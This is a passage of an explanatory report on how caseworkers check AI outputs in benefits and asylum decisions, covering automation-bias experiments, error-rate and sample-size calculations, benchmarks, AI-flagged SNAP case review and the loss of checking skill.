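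A falling error rate also weakens the financial case for checking. In an invented example, a check takes 5 minutes and finds every error. If the tool makes an error in 9% of cases, the check saves staff time as long as correcting an error later would take more than about 56 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1%, the later correction would have to take more than 8 hours. If corrections take less time than that, a manager who counts only staff time, and not the harm a wrong refusal does to the claimant, would have a good reason to drop the check.

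## Whether staff notice the machine's errors

Unlike the five-minute check in that example, no real check finds every error. How many errors a caseworker finds depends on their knowledge, their caseload, the form of the output and how prone they are to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence.

### Why people accept a wrong output

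Checking a summary against a long transcript takes sustained attention. The caseworker has to remember the summary, follow the claimant's story and keep the legal test in mind, usually while other cases wait.

Checking also takes a lot of time. If a thorough check takes 20 minutes and one summary in 100 contains a serious error, staff spend about 33 hours checking for each serious error they find, even if they miss none. Each check takes time out of the caseworker's day, while a missed error usually harms someone else, months later.

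Trust builds up from earlier correct outputs. If a tool gets one output in 50 wrong, a caseworker who checks 50 outputs perfectly still has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of finding no errors. One who checks carelessly is even more likely to find none, and may take that as a reason to check less. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A more accurate tool can still be safer overall, even if its users are much worse at checking it. If staff catch half the errors of a tool that is wrong 9% of the time, 4.5% of its outputs are still wrong after checking, whereas a tool that is wrong 1% of the time lets through only 1% even if nobody checks it.

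A first draft also influences what the caseworker looks for. If the summary gives a land dispute as the reason a man fled, a caseworker who then reads the transcript will look for the land dispute and may miss a sentence about political meetings. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of a first figure or account, and it can affect people who read every page.

### Scores, summaries and drafted decisions

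To check an urgency flag on a letter, a caseworker has to decide whether a short text is urgent. The flag comes with no argument that could persuade them, but also no reasoning to check, so they have to judge the letter for themselves.

A summary contains many statements that the caseworker can check one by one. Its influence is harder to notice than a flag's because it makes no recommendation. Staff can sincerely believe that they reached the decision alone, as the Home Office's interviewees did, even though the summary determined which facts they had in mind.

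A drafted decision includes a conclusion and the reasons for it. A caseworker who disagrees with a draft may have to write a new decision, whereas disagreeing with a flag only means changing one entry. Disagreement therefore takes the most time with drafted decisions, which are the output that matters most to the claimant.

Omissions are easier to see in a pre-filled form than in a summary, because they leave an empty box. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a tool from Nava, a US company that builds software for public services. The tool searches an organisation's databases and fills in a benefit application while the caseworker talks to the client, and the caseworker then corrects and approves the form. A wrong income figure looks just like a right one, but the caseworker can check it with the client during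 the conversation.

The experiments below all use predictions, labels or short answers, because researchers can easily mark these as right or wrong. This makes the experiments weaker evidence about long summaries and drafted decisions, where omissions matter most.

### Experiments with officials and benefits advisers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the second experiment had the same result.

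The researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias, but their test compared two kinds of adviser. If participants deferred too much to both, the test would show no difference, and staff in a real office would still follow wrong advice.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern is called selective adherence, and an agency's overall figures can hide it. Staff might accept 80% of negative recommendations overall, but 90% for one nationality and 70% for another.

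The third experiment, with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or apply to countries without such a scandal.

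A trial in Los Angeles directly tested what happens when a chatbot is wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The questions were deliberately hard and reflected mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases.

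The researchers randomly assigned 31 participants to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. The wrong suggestions were mostly unaltered text from OpenAI models, and experts helped pick the most plausible ones.

Participants who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with a chatbot answered 70% correctly. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score to 57%. These averages don't show the effect of wrong suggestions. The table below gives the results for the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion. The last column is calculated from their figures.

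| Questions | Right without a chatbot | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

If $h$ is the share of people who answer correctly alone, $r$ the share after a right suggestion and $w$ the share after a wrong one, the chatbot helps on average only if its accuracy is above

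$$a = \frac{h - w}{r - w}$$

Almost any chatbot would help staff with hard questions, which they often get wrong on their own, but on easy questions it has to be right more than four times in five to help. Most questions are easy for an agency specialist who knows the programme well. If she would be right 95% of the time alone, 98% after a correct suggestion and 60% after a wrong one (invented figures), the chatbot would need to be right more than 92% of the time to improve her accuracy.

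The formula assumes that a chatbot's quality doesn't affect how people react to its suggestions, and the trial supports this. Participants' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the share who followed them did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Participants who had agreed with more suggestions before were slightly more likely to agree again.

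The result for easy questions is based on only four questions. The researchers also asked participants not to use search engines or other tools, so the trial tested whether people recognise an error from memory. It doesn't show how many errors they would find if they had the rules and time to read them.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, they scored 76%, about 20 points less than if they had accepted every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think that, as chatbots improve, staff rejecting correct answers will be a much larger problem than staff accepting wrong ones. Their prediction is reasonable for advisers who cover a dozen programmes and get half of these questions wrong on their own, but less convincing for officials who decide one kind of claim all day, because they have less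 to gain from the advice.

The same project piloted a working chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). About 65% used it, with an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites with active training and encouragement from the organisation. Reasons for not using it included rarely needing it and worrying that its rules were out of date (Nava, *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot*, 2025).

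Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 40%. This appears to come from the randomised trial, not the pilot, and to be a relative increase, since a rise from 49% to 70% is 21 percentage points. They don't say in their summary how often the chatbot was wrong during the pilot or whether users noticed. In a separate test on 89 questions, the chatbot was right 85% of the time when it chose from a list and 76% when it answered in its own words. If live questions had been equally hard, a user with 14 prompts would have received about three wrong answers. The live questions were probably easier, but the number of wrong answers, and how many reached clients, would have been more useful than the satisfaction score.

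### Evidence from other kinds of work

The largest experiment on correcting AI output did not involve caseworkers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) paid 2,784 people recruited online to extract greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Each person worked through ten tables with a suggested figure labelled as AI output. The researchers had written the suggestions and included four types of error that language models commonly make at this task. According to Bengio and colleagues, participants corrected fewer errors if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

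Unlike the advisers in Los Angeles, these participants had the source in front of them. Comparing a number with a table takes seconds, yet the effort of correcting it still affected the result. Online workers have no professional duty to the company whose emissions they record, so a caseworker whose decision affects a claimant's future may make more effort. But caseworkers also have longer sources to check and face heavier penalties for being slow.

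Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target in a hypothetical military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias and adjusted their trust more appropriately. The researchers think the cadets' military education and training with AI may explain this.

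The comparison can't establish that training was the cause. People who get into West Point already differ from others their age before they start there. Only 45% of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The public answered an identical survey earlier, and attitudes to AI may have changed in between. Cadets are also students, with no more experience of real targeting than the public.

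*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. The evidence for it was much weaker among experts doing their own kind of task, such as doctors assessing patients. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and a study with few experts can easily miss a real effect. Still, the review gives reason not to apply results from online workers directly to caseworkers.

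### Expertise, caseload and rare errors

The findings on cadets and the survey suggest that trained people resist wrong advice better, but the Los Angeles trial suggests otherwise. Caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly linked to their scores, and knowing the answer gave them little protection against wrong advice. Of those who would have answered an easy question correctly alone, about six in ten got it wrong after a wrong suggestion, and the proportion was almost the same for questions of medium difficulty.

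Part of the conflict comes from different meanings of expertise. The advisers had four years of experience on average, but only 4% were very familiar with the material in the test. An official who applies the same rules every day is closer to the experts in the survey. The type of error matters too. An expert will quickly notice a rule that doesn't exist, or a journey that was impossible on the stated date. But if a claimant was arrested twice and the summary mentions only one arrest, she can't tell from her knowledge of the law that the other is missing. Her expertise helps with errors of that kind only if she reads the source.

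Whether staff notice the machine's errors depends on their caseload. Ziadeh and Knoche describe overloaded users who either accept the recommendation to avoid the mental work or stop using the system. In a test by Gosciak and colleagues, 37% of participants failed a question designed to catch people who were not reading closely, even though they had no backlog or waiting client. Those who failed were not significantly less accurate than the others, however, so inattention alone doesn't explain why wrong suggestions misled people.

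Expertise is also scarce in offices with high turnover, such as the Home Office's asylum teams. Even if long experience helps reviewers notice the machine's errors, staff in these offices often leave before they gain it.

Whether staff notice rare errors is the least tested part of the question. Participants with a 98% accurate chatbot saw one wrong suggestion in the whole test, and at an error rate of 1% most people would have seen none. To observe 400 encounters with an error at that rate, researchers would need staff to review 40,000 outputs. No experiment described here came close to that, although Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that reviewers do worse when errors are rare. An agency with a live tool reviews that many outputs in its normal work, so it could run the experiment at little extra cost.

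### Changing the reviewer's task

Source links are the most common remedy. Nava's *Assistive Chatbot* returns an answer with direct quotations from its sources so that caseworkers can verify it during a call. The Los Angeles trial did not test whether this helps, and Gosciak and colleagues are now studying it. They cite earlier work in which citations raised people's trust in an answer, which helps only if the answer is right or the reader opens the source. One user quoted by Nava liked the chatbot because they didn't have to search elsewhere, but this saves work only if the quoted passage contains the whole rule.

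The result from *Bias in the Loop* supports making it as easy to correct an output as to accept it. Many systems ask officials for a written reason only when they disagree with the tool, so a caseworker under pressure can avoid that work by agreeing. An agency could ask for a short reason either way, or in a random selection of cases, although this would use up some of the time the tool saves.

Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier research that warnings about a chatbot's limits work, and they caution that warnings may also reduce trust in correct answers. Confidence scores can fail when people and the model make the same mistakes. A confusing rule may mislead both the caseworker and the model, and their agreement then looks like confirmation that the answer is correct.

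The system can also withhold output that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The equivalent in triage would be staff assuming that an unlabelled letter contains no problem. An agency that adopted this method would have to make clear when the tool had not assessed a letter.

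Deciding before seeing the output should weaken anchoring, but none of these experiments compared it with the usual order. In Kahn and colleagues' study, everyone decided first, so the study can't show how much this helps. Even after deciding first, members of the public showed some automation bias.

The Los Angeles figures give a rough estimate of where it would help for caseworkers to write down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, then look up the rule whenever the two differ. On easy questions, 75% of people answer correctly alone, so at least 75% of wrong suggestions would lead them to look up the rule. About 25% of correct suggestions would too, which is a tolerable number of unnecessary searches. On hard questions, only 22% of wrong suggestions would be sure to trigger a search, and 78% of correct ones would trigger an unnecessary one. Deciding first therefore takes little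 time and works fairly well where staff know the subject, but is slow and unreliable where they don't.

Having staff read the source before they see the AI's output works better for some outputs than others. Reading a letter before seeing its label takes a minute or two, but reading a whole transcript first would cancel the time the summary saves. As a compromise, agencies could require this for a random share of cases, or for refusals, where a missed fact does the most damage.

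The last remedy is to plant known errors in the outputs that staff review. Gosciak and colleagues and *Bias in the Loop* both did this to measure how people react to mistakes, but neither tested whether regular planting makes staff more alert. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives the remedy some indirect support, because planted errors make a reliable tool look less reliable. For the same reason, planting could lead staff to reject more correct outputs, so an agency should count those rejections too.

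Planted errors also allow an agency to estimate how many real ones its staff miss. If an office plants 100 errors in its summaries and staff catch 60, their detection rate is about 60%. If they also report 30 genuine errors in the same period, the true number is probably around

$$\frac{30}{0.6} = 50$$

and about 20 have got through. This only works if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Wrong dates are easy to plant and easy to find, and an office that used only these would overestimate its staff. It would also have to plant omissions, by deleting a relevant fact from a correct summary, and restore every deleted fact before anyone decides the claim.

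Without such tests, agencies learn mainly about the errors that somebody happens to notice. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in UK public services, a participant described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and saw that the summary contained "something completely different". The participant said the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. The social worker had presumably done the assessment herself or knew it well. If she had not read the summary closely, the interviewers would not have heard about the error.

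## Checking by sample, by test and by a second model

Source links, planted errors and deciding before seeing the output are all meant to help individual caseworkers check better. Some lawyers and computer scientists would rather measure how often staff and software together get a case wrong. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) make the legal argument for this in *Evaluation as Due Process*. One of them used to lead work on modernising unemployment insurance at the US Department of Labor.

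### The argument against reading every output

Due process is the US constitutional rule that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, including benefits they are entitled to. Under the Supreme Court case Mathews v. Eldridge, courts decide how much procedure is fair by weighing what the claimant could lose, the risk of a wrong decision (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interests, including cost. Ho and colleagues point out that an agency that has never measured its error rate doesn't know that risk and can't tell whether having an official approve each output reduces it.

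Ho and colleagues think that review at the final decision comes too late. An official who sees a finished recommendation can reject it, but often can't see why the tool made it or how many other claims have the same fault. The experiments on automation bias support this view, since many people who would have been right alone followed a wrong suggestion. Ho and colleagues want experienced civil servants to set the performance standards, test the tool before launch and audit random samples afterwards. The same staff would still decide complicated claims and appeals.

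Two court cases show why checks should cover the whole system, including notices and staffing. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. The federal lawsuit shrank to four plaintiffs because the claimants' situations differed too much for a class action, and it mostly concerned the notices they had received, not the software's design. Missouri's food assistance agency, which had not automated, was so short of staff that applicants couldn't get the required interview, and it then denied their claims because they had not been interviewed. The judge ordered the agency to measure and report its call waiting times and the share of denials for missed interviews.

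Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly requires agencies to evaluate AI in this way. They also warn that a duty applying only to AI could protect manual systems that nobody measures either.

The strongest objection is that an accurate error rate doesn't help the person whose claim is among the errors. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the US digital rights organisation CDT, argues that AI in public benefits needs oversight by people with the power to change or suspend the system, even where its use is appropriate. It also notes that there is little research on what this oversight should look like. The two positions are compatible, because someone who can suspend a tool needs an error rate to decide when to do so, and a tool with a known error rate still needs a person who can correct individual cases.

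### An outside test of state chatbots

Ho and colleagues tried their approach on chatbots that answer questions about unemployment insurance on state websites. These chatbots don't decide claims, but a wrong answer can stop someone from applying. They found chatbots in 26 states and asked each one how to file a claim, which documents to have ready, and whether someone who quit for health reasons is eligible. Only 14 gave a helpful answer to the first question, 8 to the second and 6 to the third. Georgia had advertised that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents.

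Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI and did much better on these questions. The researchers then gave them 11 harder ones.

| State | Correct | Wrong, partly wrong or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mississippi | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Michigan | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The chatbots did well on questions about reasons for leaving a job. Most of their errors were in dates and sums. Florida's chatbot stated correctly that a claimant needed 1.5 times the $3,000 earned in her best quarter, but then concluded that $7,000 was not enough. A claimant who believed this might never apply, and she would have no reason to complain in a satisfaction survey.

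Eleven questions are too few to rank the states reliably. Even if they were a random selection of everything claimants ask, Indiana's true accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. Results also go out of date. When the researchers first tested Indiana's chatbot in August 2024, it contradicted the state's own handbook on several questions, but by July 2025 it made only one mistake. Still, the test was cheap, and it found errors that the states had not reported.

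### Test calls at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has measured the accuracy of its telephone advice for decades. It began answering tax questions by phone in 1974, and a small GAO audit in 1978 found that about 87% of the answers were correct. By 1987, with better questions and sampling, GAO found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. The IRS objected to GAO's methods and built its own system of test calls in 1988. GAO found that system reliable a year later.

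The IRS therefore had a human baseline when it introduced software. In 1989 it piloted an "expert system" that guided staff through the questions to ask a caller, and early results showed accuracy 21 percentage points higher. GAO then found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had done more testing. An agency that bought a language model today because of a similar pilot could also fail to check how staff used it.

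For 2023, the IRS reported that 91.4% of its answers on tax law were accurate, based on a random sample of recorded calls. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) assessed two IRS phone lines in *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026). Its auditors listened to 200 calls and found that 52 callers (26%) had not received quality service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. With that many calls, the true share could be between about 20% and 32%. This doesn't contradict the IRS's figure, because quality service covers more than accuracy and the calls came from particular lines.

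State unemployment offices have no comparable system for their phone lines. Independent researchers had to make 2,000 calls in 2021 to learn that fewer than 40% reached a person.

### How many cases a sample needs

Quality assurance applies the same idea to finished cases. Specialists rework a random sample and count the errors. If they expect an error rate of $p$ and want to know it to within $d$ at 95% confidence, the number of cases they need is

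$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For an error rate near 9% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.09 \times 0.91}{0.02^2} \approx 787$$

An agency needs to check about 787 transcripts for a margin of error of two points, and four times as many, about 3,150, for a margin of one point. The Home Office's dip-sample of asylum decisions, drawn from a few hundred logged cases, was too small for either. If a specialist needs 72 minutes per transcript, as unaided caseworkers did in the pilot, checking 787 transcripts would take about 940 hours, more than half a year of one person's work.

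The agency must also decide what counts as one case, since VA's accuracy was 94% when it counted issues and 83% when it counted claims. A larger sample doesn't make up for reviewers who miss errors. If they overlook a third of the errors, they will report an error rate of 6% when the true rate is 9%.

A random sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of cases were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). So an agency that finds no errors in 300 cases can say only that its error rate is probably below about 1%. If it handles 500,000 claims a year, it could still be making almost 5,000 wrong decisions.

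Suppose one claim in 10,000 contains an error that puts someone in danger, such as a refusal that overlooks an account of torture. An agency of that size would make 50 such errors a year, and a sample of 787 would miss all of them about 92% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 cases. Reviewers can more practically check the cases where severe errors are likely, such as every refusal in which the claimant reported torture. They can also use a general sample to estimate the overall error rate.

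**Small groups.** If a group makes up 4% of claimants, a random sample of 787 contains about 31 of its members. Three errors among those 31 would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere between 2% and 26%. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a decision tool for child protection, had this problem. Disparities in harm between groups were about half as large when staff used the tool, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. An agency can solve this by drawing a separate sample of 787 from each group it is concerned about. It then has to know who belongs to each group, and some people, such as those with dyslexia or limited English, are difficult to identify.

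A model's accuracy can change after launch. During the pandemic, Wisconsin worked with Google on a machine-learning model that decided which held unemployment claims the state could release. The state cleared its backlog in about a month, and an official said the model "made no mistakes". According to Ho and colleagues, state auditors later found that the agency had tested the model's accuracy only before launch, and that the projected weekly error rate over six months of use ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. Human decisions may have been no better, since federal reviews find faults in about 30% of them, but those reviews also count procedural faults such as a poor explanation.

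That comparison is possible only if people still decide some cases without the tool. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose "prospective benchmarking", in which agencies reserve a random set of cases for manual decisions so that the agency, courts and the public can compare the results with the machine's. Prospective benchmarking needs larger samples than measuring a single error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 9% to 11%, an agency would need about 3,500 cases decided with the tool and 3,500 without.

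### Tests that experts write

Before launch, an agency has no live outputs to sample, so it needs a benchmark, a set of questions or documents with known correct answers. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, built one for the German public sector at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's identity documents. They compared 39 language models on ten German-language datasets, with tasks that include summarising texts, answering questions and extracting topics. The researchers say that German public bodies often choose a model because of press coverage or the country it comes from. In their tests, no model was best at everything, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its quality.

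The researchers built some of the datasets themselves because most existing tests are in English and deal with American subjects, and translating them would change only the language. They keep these datasets private, since a model may have seen a public test during training and learned the answers. Some datasets are "gold standard", which usually means that people wrote or checked the answers, and others are "silver standard", which usually means less human checking. AI models score some of the outputs, so the researchers tested whether those judges gave stable scores and agreed with each other. A test like this helps an agency choose a model, but the agency still has to find out how the model performs on its own case files.

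The amount of expert time needed is clearer for US unemployment law. Every year, federal attorneys spend over six months comparing the states' laws and publish the results in about 200 pages of tables. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three AI research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on those tables. Two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, answered 58% and 64% of the questions correctly. STARA, which some of the researchers had helped to develop, answered 83% correctly.

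When the researchers checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that many were the attorneys' errors. The tables listed ten states in which unemployed people can start a business while they receive benefits, and STARA found five more. Such corrections raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%, changing about 150 answers from wrong to right. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 92% can't be compared with 58% or 64%. They also rechecked only the questions on which STARA and the attorneys disagreed, so where both had made the same mistake, the test still counts STARA's answer as correct.

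The quality of an answer key depends on the people who write it, and even specialists with six months leave things out. Disagreements between the tool and the key are useful because they show an expert where to look. The key also needs regular updates. In February 2025, Michigan raised the earnings a claimant needs in one quarter from $4,097 to $4,842, so a correct answer about that threshold in January was wrong by March.

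Test sets for summaries probably take more work to build. An expert has to read each file and list the facts that a summary must contain. Reading 300 asylum interview transcripts at 72 minutes each would take 360 hours, not counting the time to write the lists.

### AI review of food-assistance cases

A second model could read every file, which staff don't have time to do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates what this might save in the SNAP food assistance programme. From October 2027, any state whose overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of its SNAP benefits must pay at least 5% of the benefit costs itself. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

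To avoid this, a state can have an experienced reviewer check cases after the caseworker's preliminary decision but before the first payment. Since the state can't check every case, it has to choose which ones to review. A statistical risk model can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but it doesn't show the reviewer where the error is. Chohlas-Wood imagines a language model that reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Reviewers could combine the two by checking the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searching cases without flags.

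No language model read any case in this study. Chohlas-Wood took federal audit records from fiscal 2024, in which auditors had already identified the errors, and simulated the flags under these assumptions:

| | Ordinary check of one part of a case | Check of one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that the AI flags an error visible in the file | Not applicable | 80% |
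| Share of flags that are real errors | Not applicable | 80% |

Of the 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%, the risk model alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. In states where both the combined method and the risk model succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. This comparison leaves out building the AI tool and correcting the errors that reviewers find.

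Much of the advantage comes from the assumptions. In the simulation, reviewers with AI flags correct 64% of visible errors ($0.8 \times 0.8$), compared with 50% in an ordinary check, and take half the time. The simulation allows 20 minutes to check a household's earned and unearned income, but experienced caseworkers did this in under five minutes in a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites. When he tested other values, the combined method remained cheaper in most states, but the gap narrowed. If an ordinary check takes five minutes instead of ten, the risk model costs 3.5 times as much as the combined method instead of seven times.

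The result for AI flags alone depends mostly on which errors a model can detect. It can compare a payslip with the wage a caseworker entered, but it can't find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could detect only a narrower set of errors, such as data entry and arithmetic mistakes, AI flags alone brought 14 states below the threshold instead of 19. His combined method can also miss omissions, because reviewers who check a flag don't search the rest of that file. A reviewer checking a wrong wage on the first page could miss that a housing cost was left out on the third.

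A second model that checks summaries would have a similar weakness. If the first model left out the warehouse worker's remark about short staffing, a similar model might also treat it as unimportant. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) also found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a false earlier judgement can sway AI reviewers, even when they have gathered the correct evidence themselves.

Chohlas-Wood says it is an open question whether AI can find SNAP errors reliably enough. To find out, a state would need experts to judge independently which of a large number of case files contain errors. Only then could it know how many fewer experts it would need with the tool.

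### Who decides what the right answer is

The next table applies these methods to the imaginary agency with 500,000 claims a year, where a caseworker can decide 500 a year by hand. It assumes 1,600 working hours a year and one hour to check an output fully against the file.

| Method | Full-time experts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check every output | 310 | Errors that tired or rushed staff overlook |
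| Check 787 random outputs each quarter | 2 | Rare errors, small groups |
| Decide 3,500 claims without the tool, then check those and 3,500 others | 11 | Rare errors, small groups |
| Have two experts each decide 300 past claims as a test set | 1 | Changes in rules or claims after the test |
| Check AI flags on 15% of claims, at 5 minutes each | 4 | Errors the second model also misses |

An agency could use all of the last four methods with 18 people, while checking every output would take 310. This difference is a practical argument for measurement. But the 18 have to be better than the average caseworker, because they decide what counts as an error. When STARA found programmes that the federal attorneys had missed, somebody still had to read the statutes to confirm that the programmes existed.

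If those people leave, the agency could treat its past decisions as the correct answers. Wisconsin's model learned from four million claims that people had already decided. But once caseworkers use an AI tool, their decisions partly reflect its output. A test built from those decisions would score a new model higher for agreeing with the old one, even where the old one was wrong. The reserved manual cases prevent this, as long as the staff can still decide them without the tool.

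Outside evaluators could do some of the checking. Ho and colleagues suggest creating independent regional centres with guaranteed funding and setting aside part of each AI contract's budget for evaluation. This would protect the tests from an agency's staff cuts. However, the centres would need people who know a particular state's rules in detail, and most of those people have probably worked for the agency.

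Even agencies with a long record of measurement are losing staff. The IRS began 2025 with about 102,000 employees and ended it with about 74,000, according to AP's *IRS did better than expected after slashing staff, except on the phone* (2026). In Germany, more than 1 million of the 5.4 million people in public service are expected to retire by 2030, which Dalerci and colleagues give as a reason for the interest in language models. The retirees will include many of the people best able to write a gold-standard answer.

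## How checking skill is learned and lost

Officials who can write a reliable answer key mostly learned how by deciding claims themselves. If a tool takes over part of that work, an agency may lose these officials without replacing them.

### How a caseworker learns to judge a file

Jennifer Pahlka co-led a California task force on unemployment claims during the pandemic. In the WhoWhatWhy podcast transcript *Schrödinger’s Government, black box*, she describes how a colleague sat with the agency's claims processors in July 2020, when 1.3 million people were waiting for a decision, and asked them questions. One man kept saying he would have to check because he was new. He had been there for 17 years, and he told the colleague that the people who really knew the work had been there for 25 years or more.

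One processor's modesty is only anecdotal evidence, but the rules he had to know are long. California's unemployment agency has an 800-page staff training manual, according to KQED's *Inside California’s Billion-Dollar Bet to Overhaul Its Embattled Unemployment System*, which cites Pahlka's book. New Jersey's labor commissioner once testified beside boxes labelled as 7,119 pages of unemployment regulations, and Pahlka guesses that California has about 10,000. The processor's habit of checking is also part of his skill. He knew which questions he couldn't safely answer from memory, and a recruit using a search tool that gives fluent policy answers may not.

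Magesh and colleagues shadowed adjudicators in Colorado and found that less experienced staff found it hard to learn to write questions that bring out the facts a decision needs. Adjudicators build their private question banks as they learn, probably keeping questions that once got useful answers. In the warehouse worker's case, "Why did you leave?" would only get her to repeat her story. The answer to "How many people were on the shift, and how many should there have been?" could decide the claim, but only someone who knows that unsafe work can justify quitting would think to ask.

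Adjudicators also learn from the replies. A vague answer shows them within days or weeks that they asked a poor question. Feedback on the decision itself takes longer and may never arrive. The Home Office, for example, could not send appeal results back to its asylum offices after it changed its casework system.

Formal training is supposed to fill such gaps. In 2021 GAO's auditors found problems with how VA managers set training goals, monitored whether claims processors completed required courses and assessed the results. Thomas told Congress in July 2026 that VA had still not explained how it would prioritise its efforts to meet those goals. VA's many new processors had to learn rules that change often, and the 2022 PACT Act made it harder to decide the date from which a veteran's payments should start. A processor has to apply many sections of law and regulation to the places and dates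 of a veteran's service and the conditions VA presumes are linked to toxic exposure. Completing a course doesn't show that a processor can apply these rules to a messy file.

### Bainbridge on operators who only monitor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar problem in factories and power plants. Computers had taken over the control of industrial processes, and the operators who used to do this work now monitored the computers and were supposed to step in when something went wrong. The central irony is that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

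Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They develop it by using it and seeing whether it worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The first people to monitor an automated plant can do so because they used to run it by hand. Bainbridge writes that the present systems are "riding on" those skills, which later operators can't be expected to have because they won't have had that experience. A supervisor who no longer practises is not much help either.

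Automation can also make the difficult parts of an operator's work more difficult "by taking away the easy parts of his task", Bainbridge writes. VA's evidence tool, for example, leaves the claims processor with the conflicting medical opinions and the payment date. When processors assembled the file themselves, they learned what was in it. Bainbridge cites memory research in which people remembered material better the more they had thought about its meaning, and wonders how much operators learn from a display so clear that they don't have to think. The same worry applies to a good summary of an asylum interview.

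Bainbridge reports the point about later generations of operators as "some concern" and has no measurements of them. Part of the paper doesn't apply to casework, because a plant operator may have minutes to act and needs practised manual skills, while a caseworker can spend an afternoon rereading the regulations. But she has to know there is something to look up, and this depends on knowledge that, on Bainbridge's account, comes only from practice.

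### Three routes of loss

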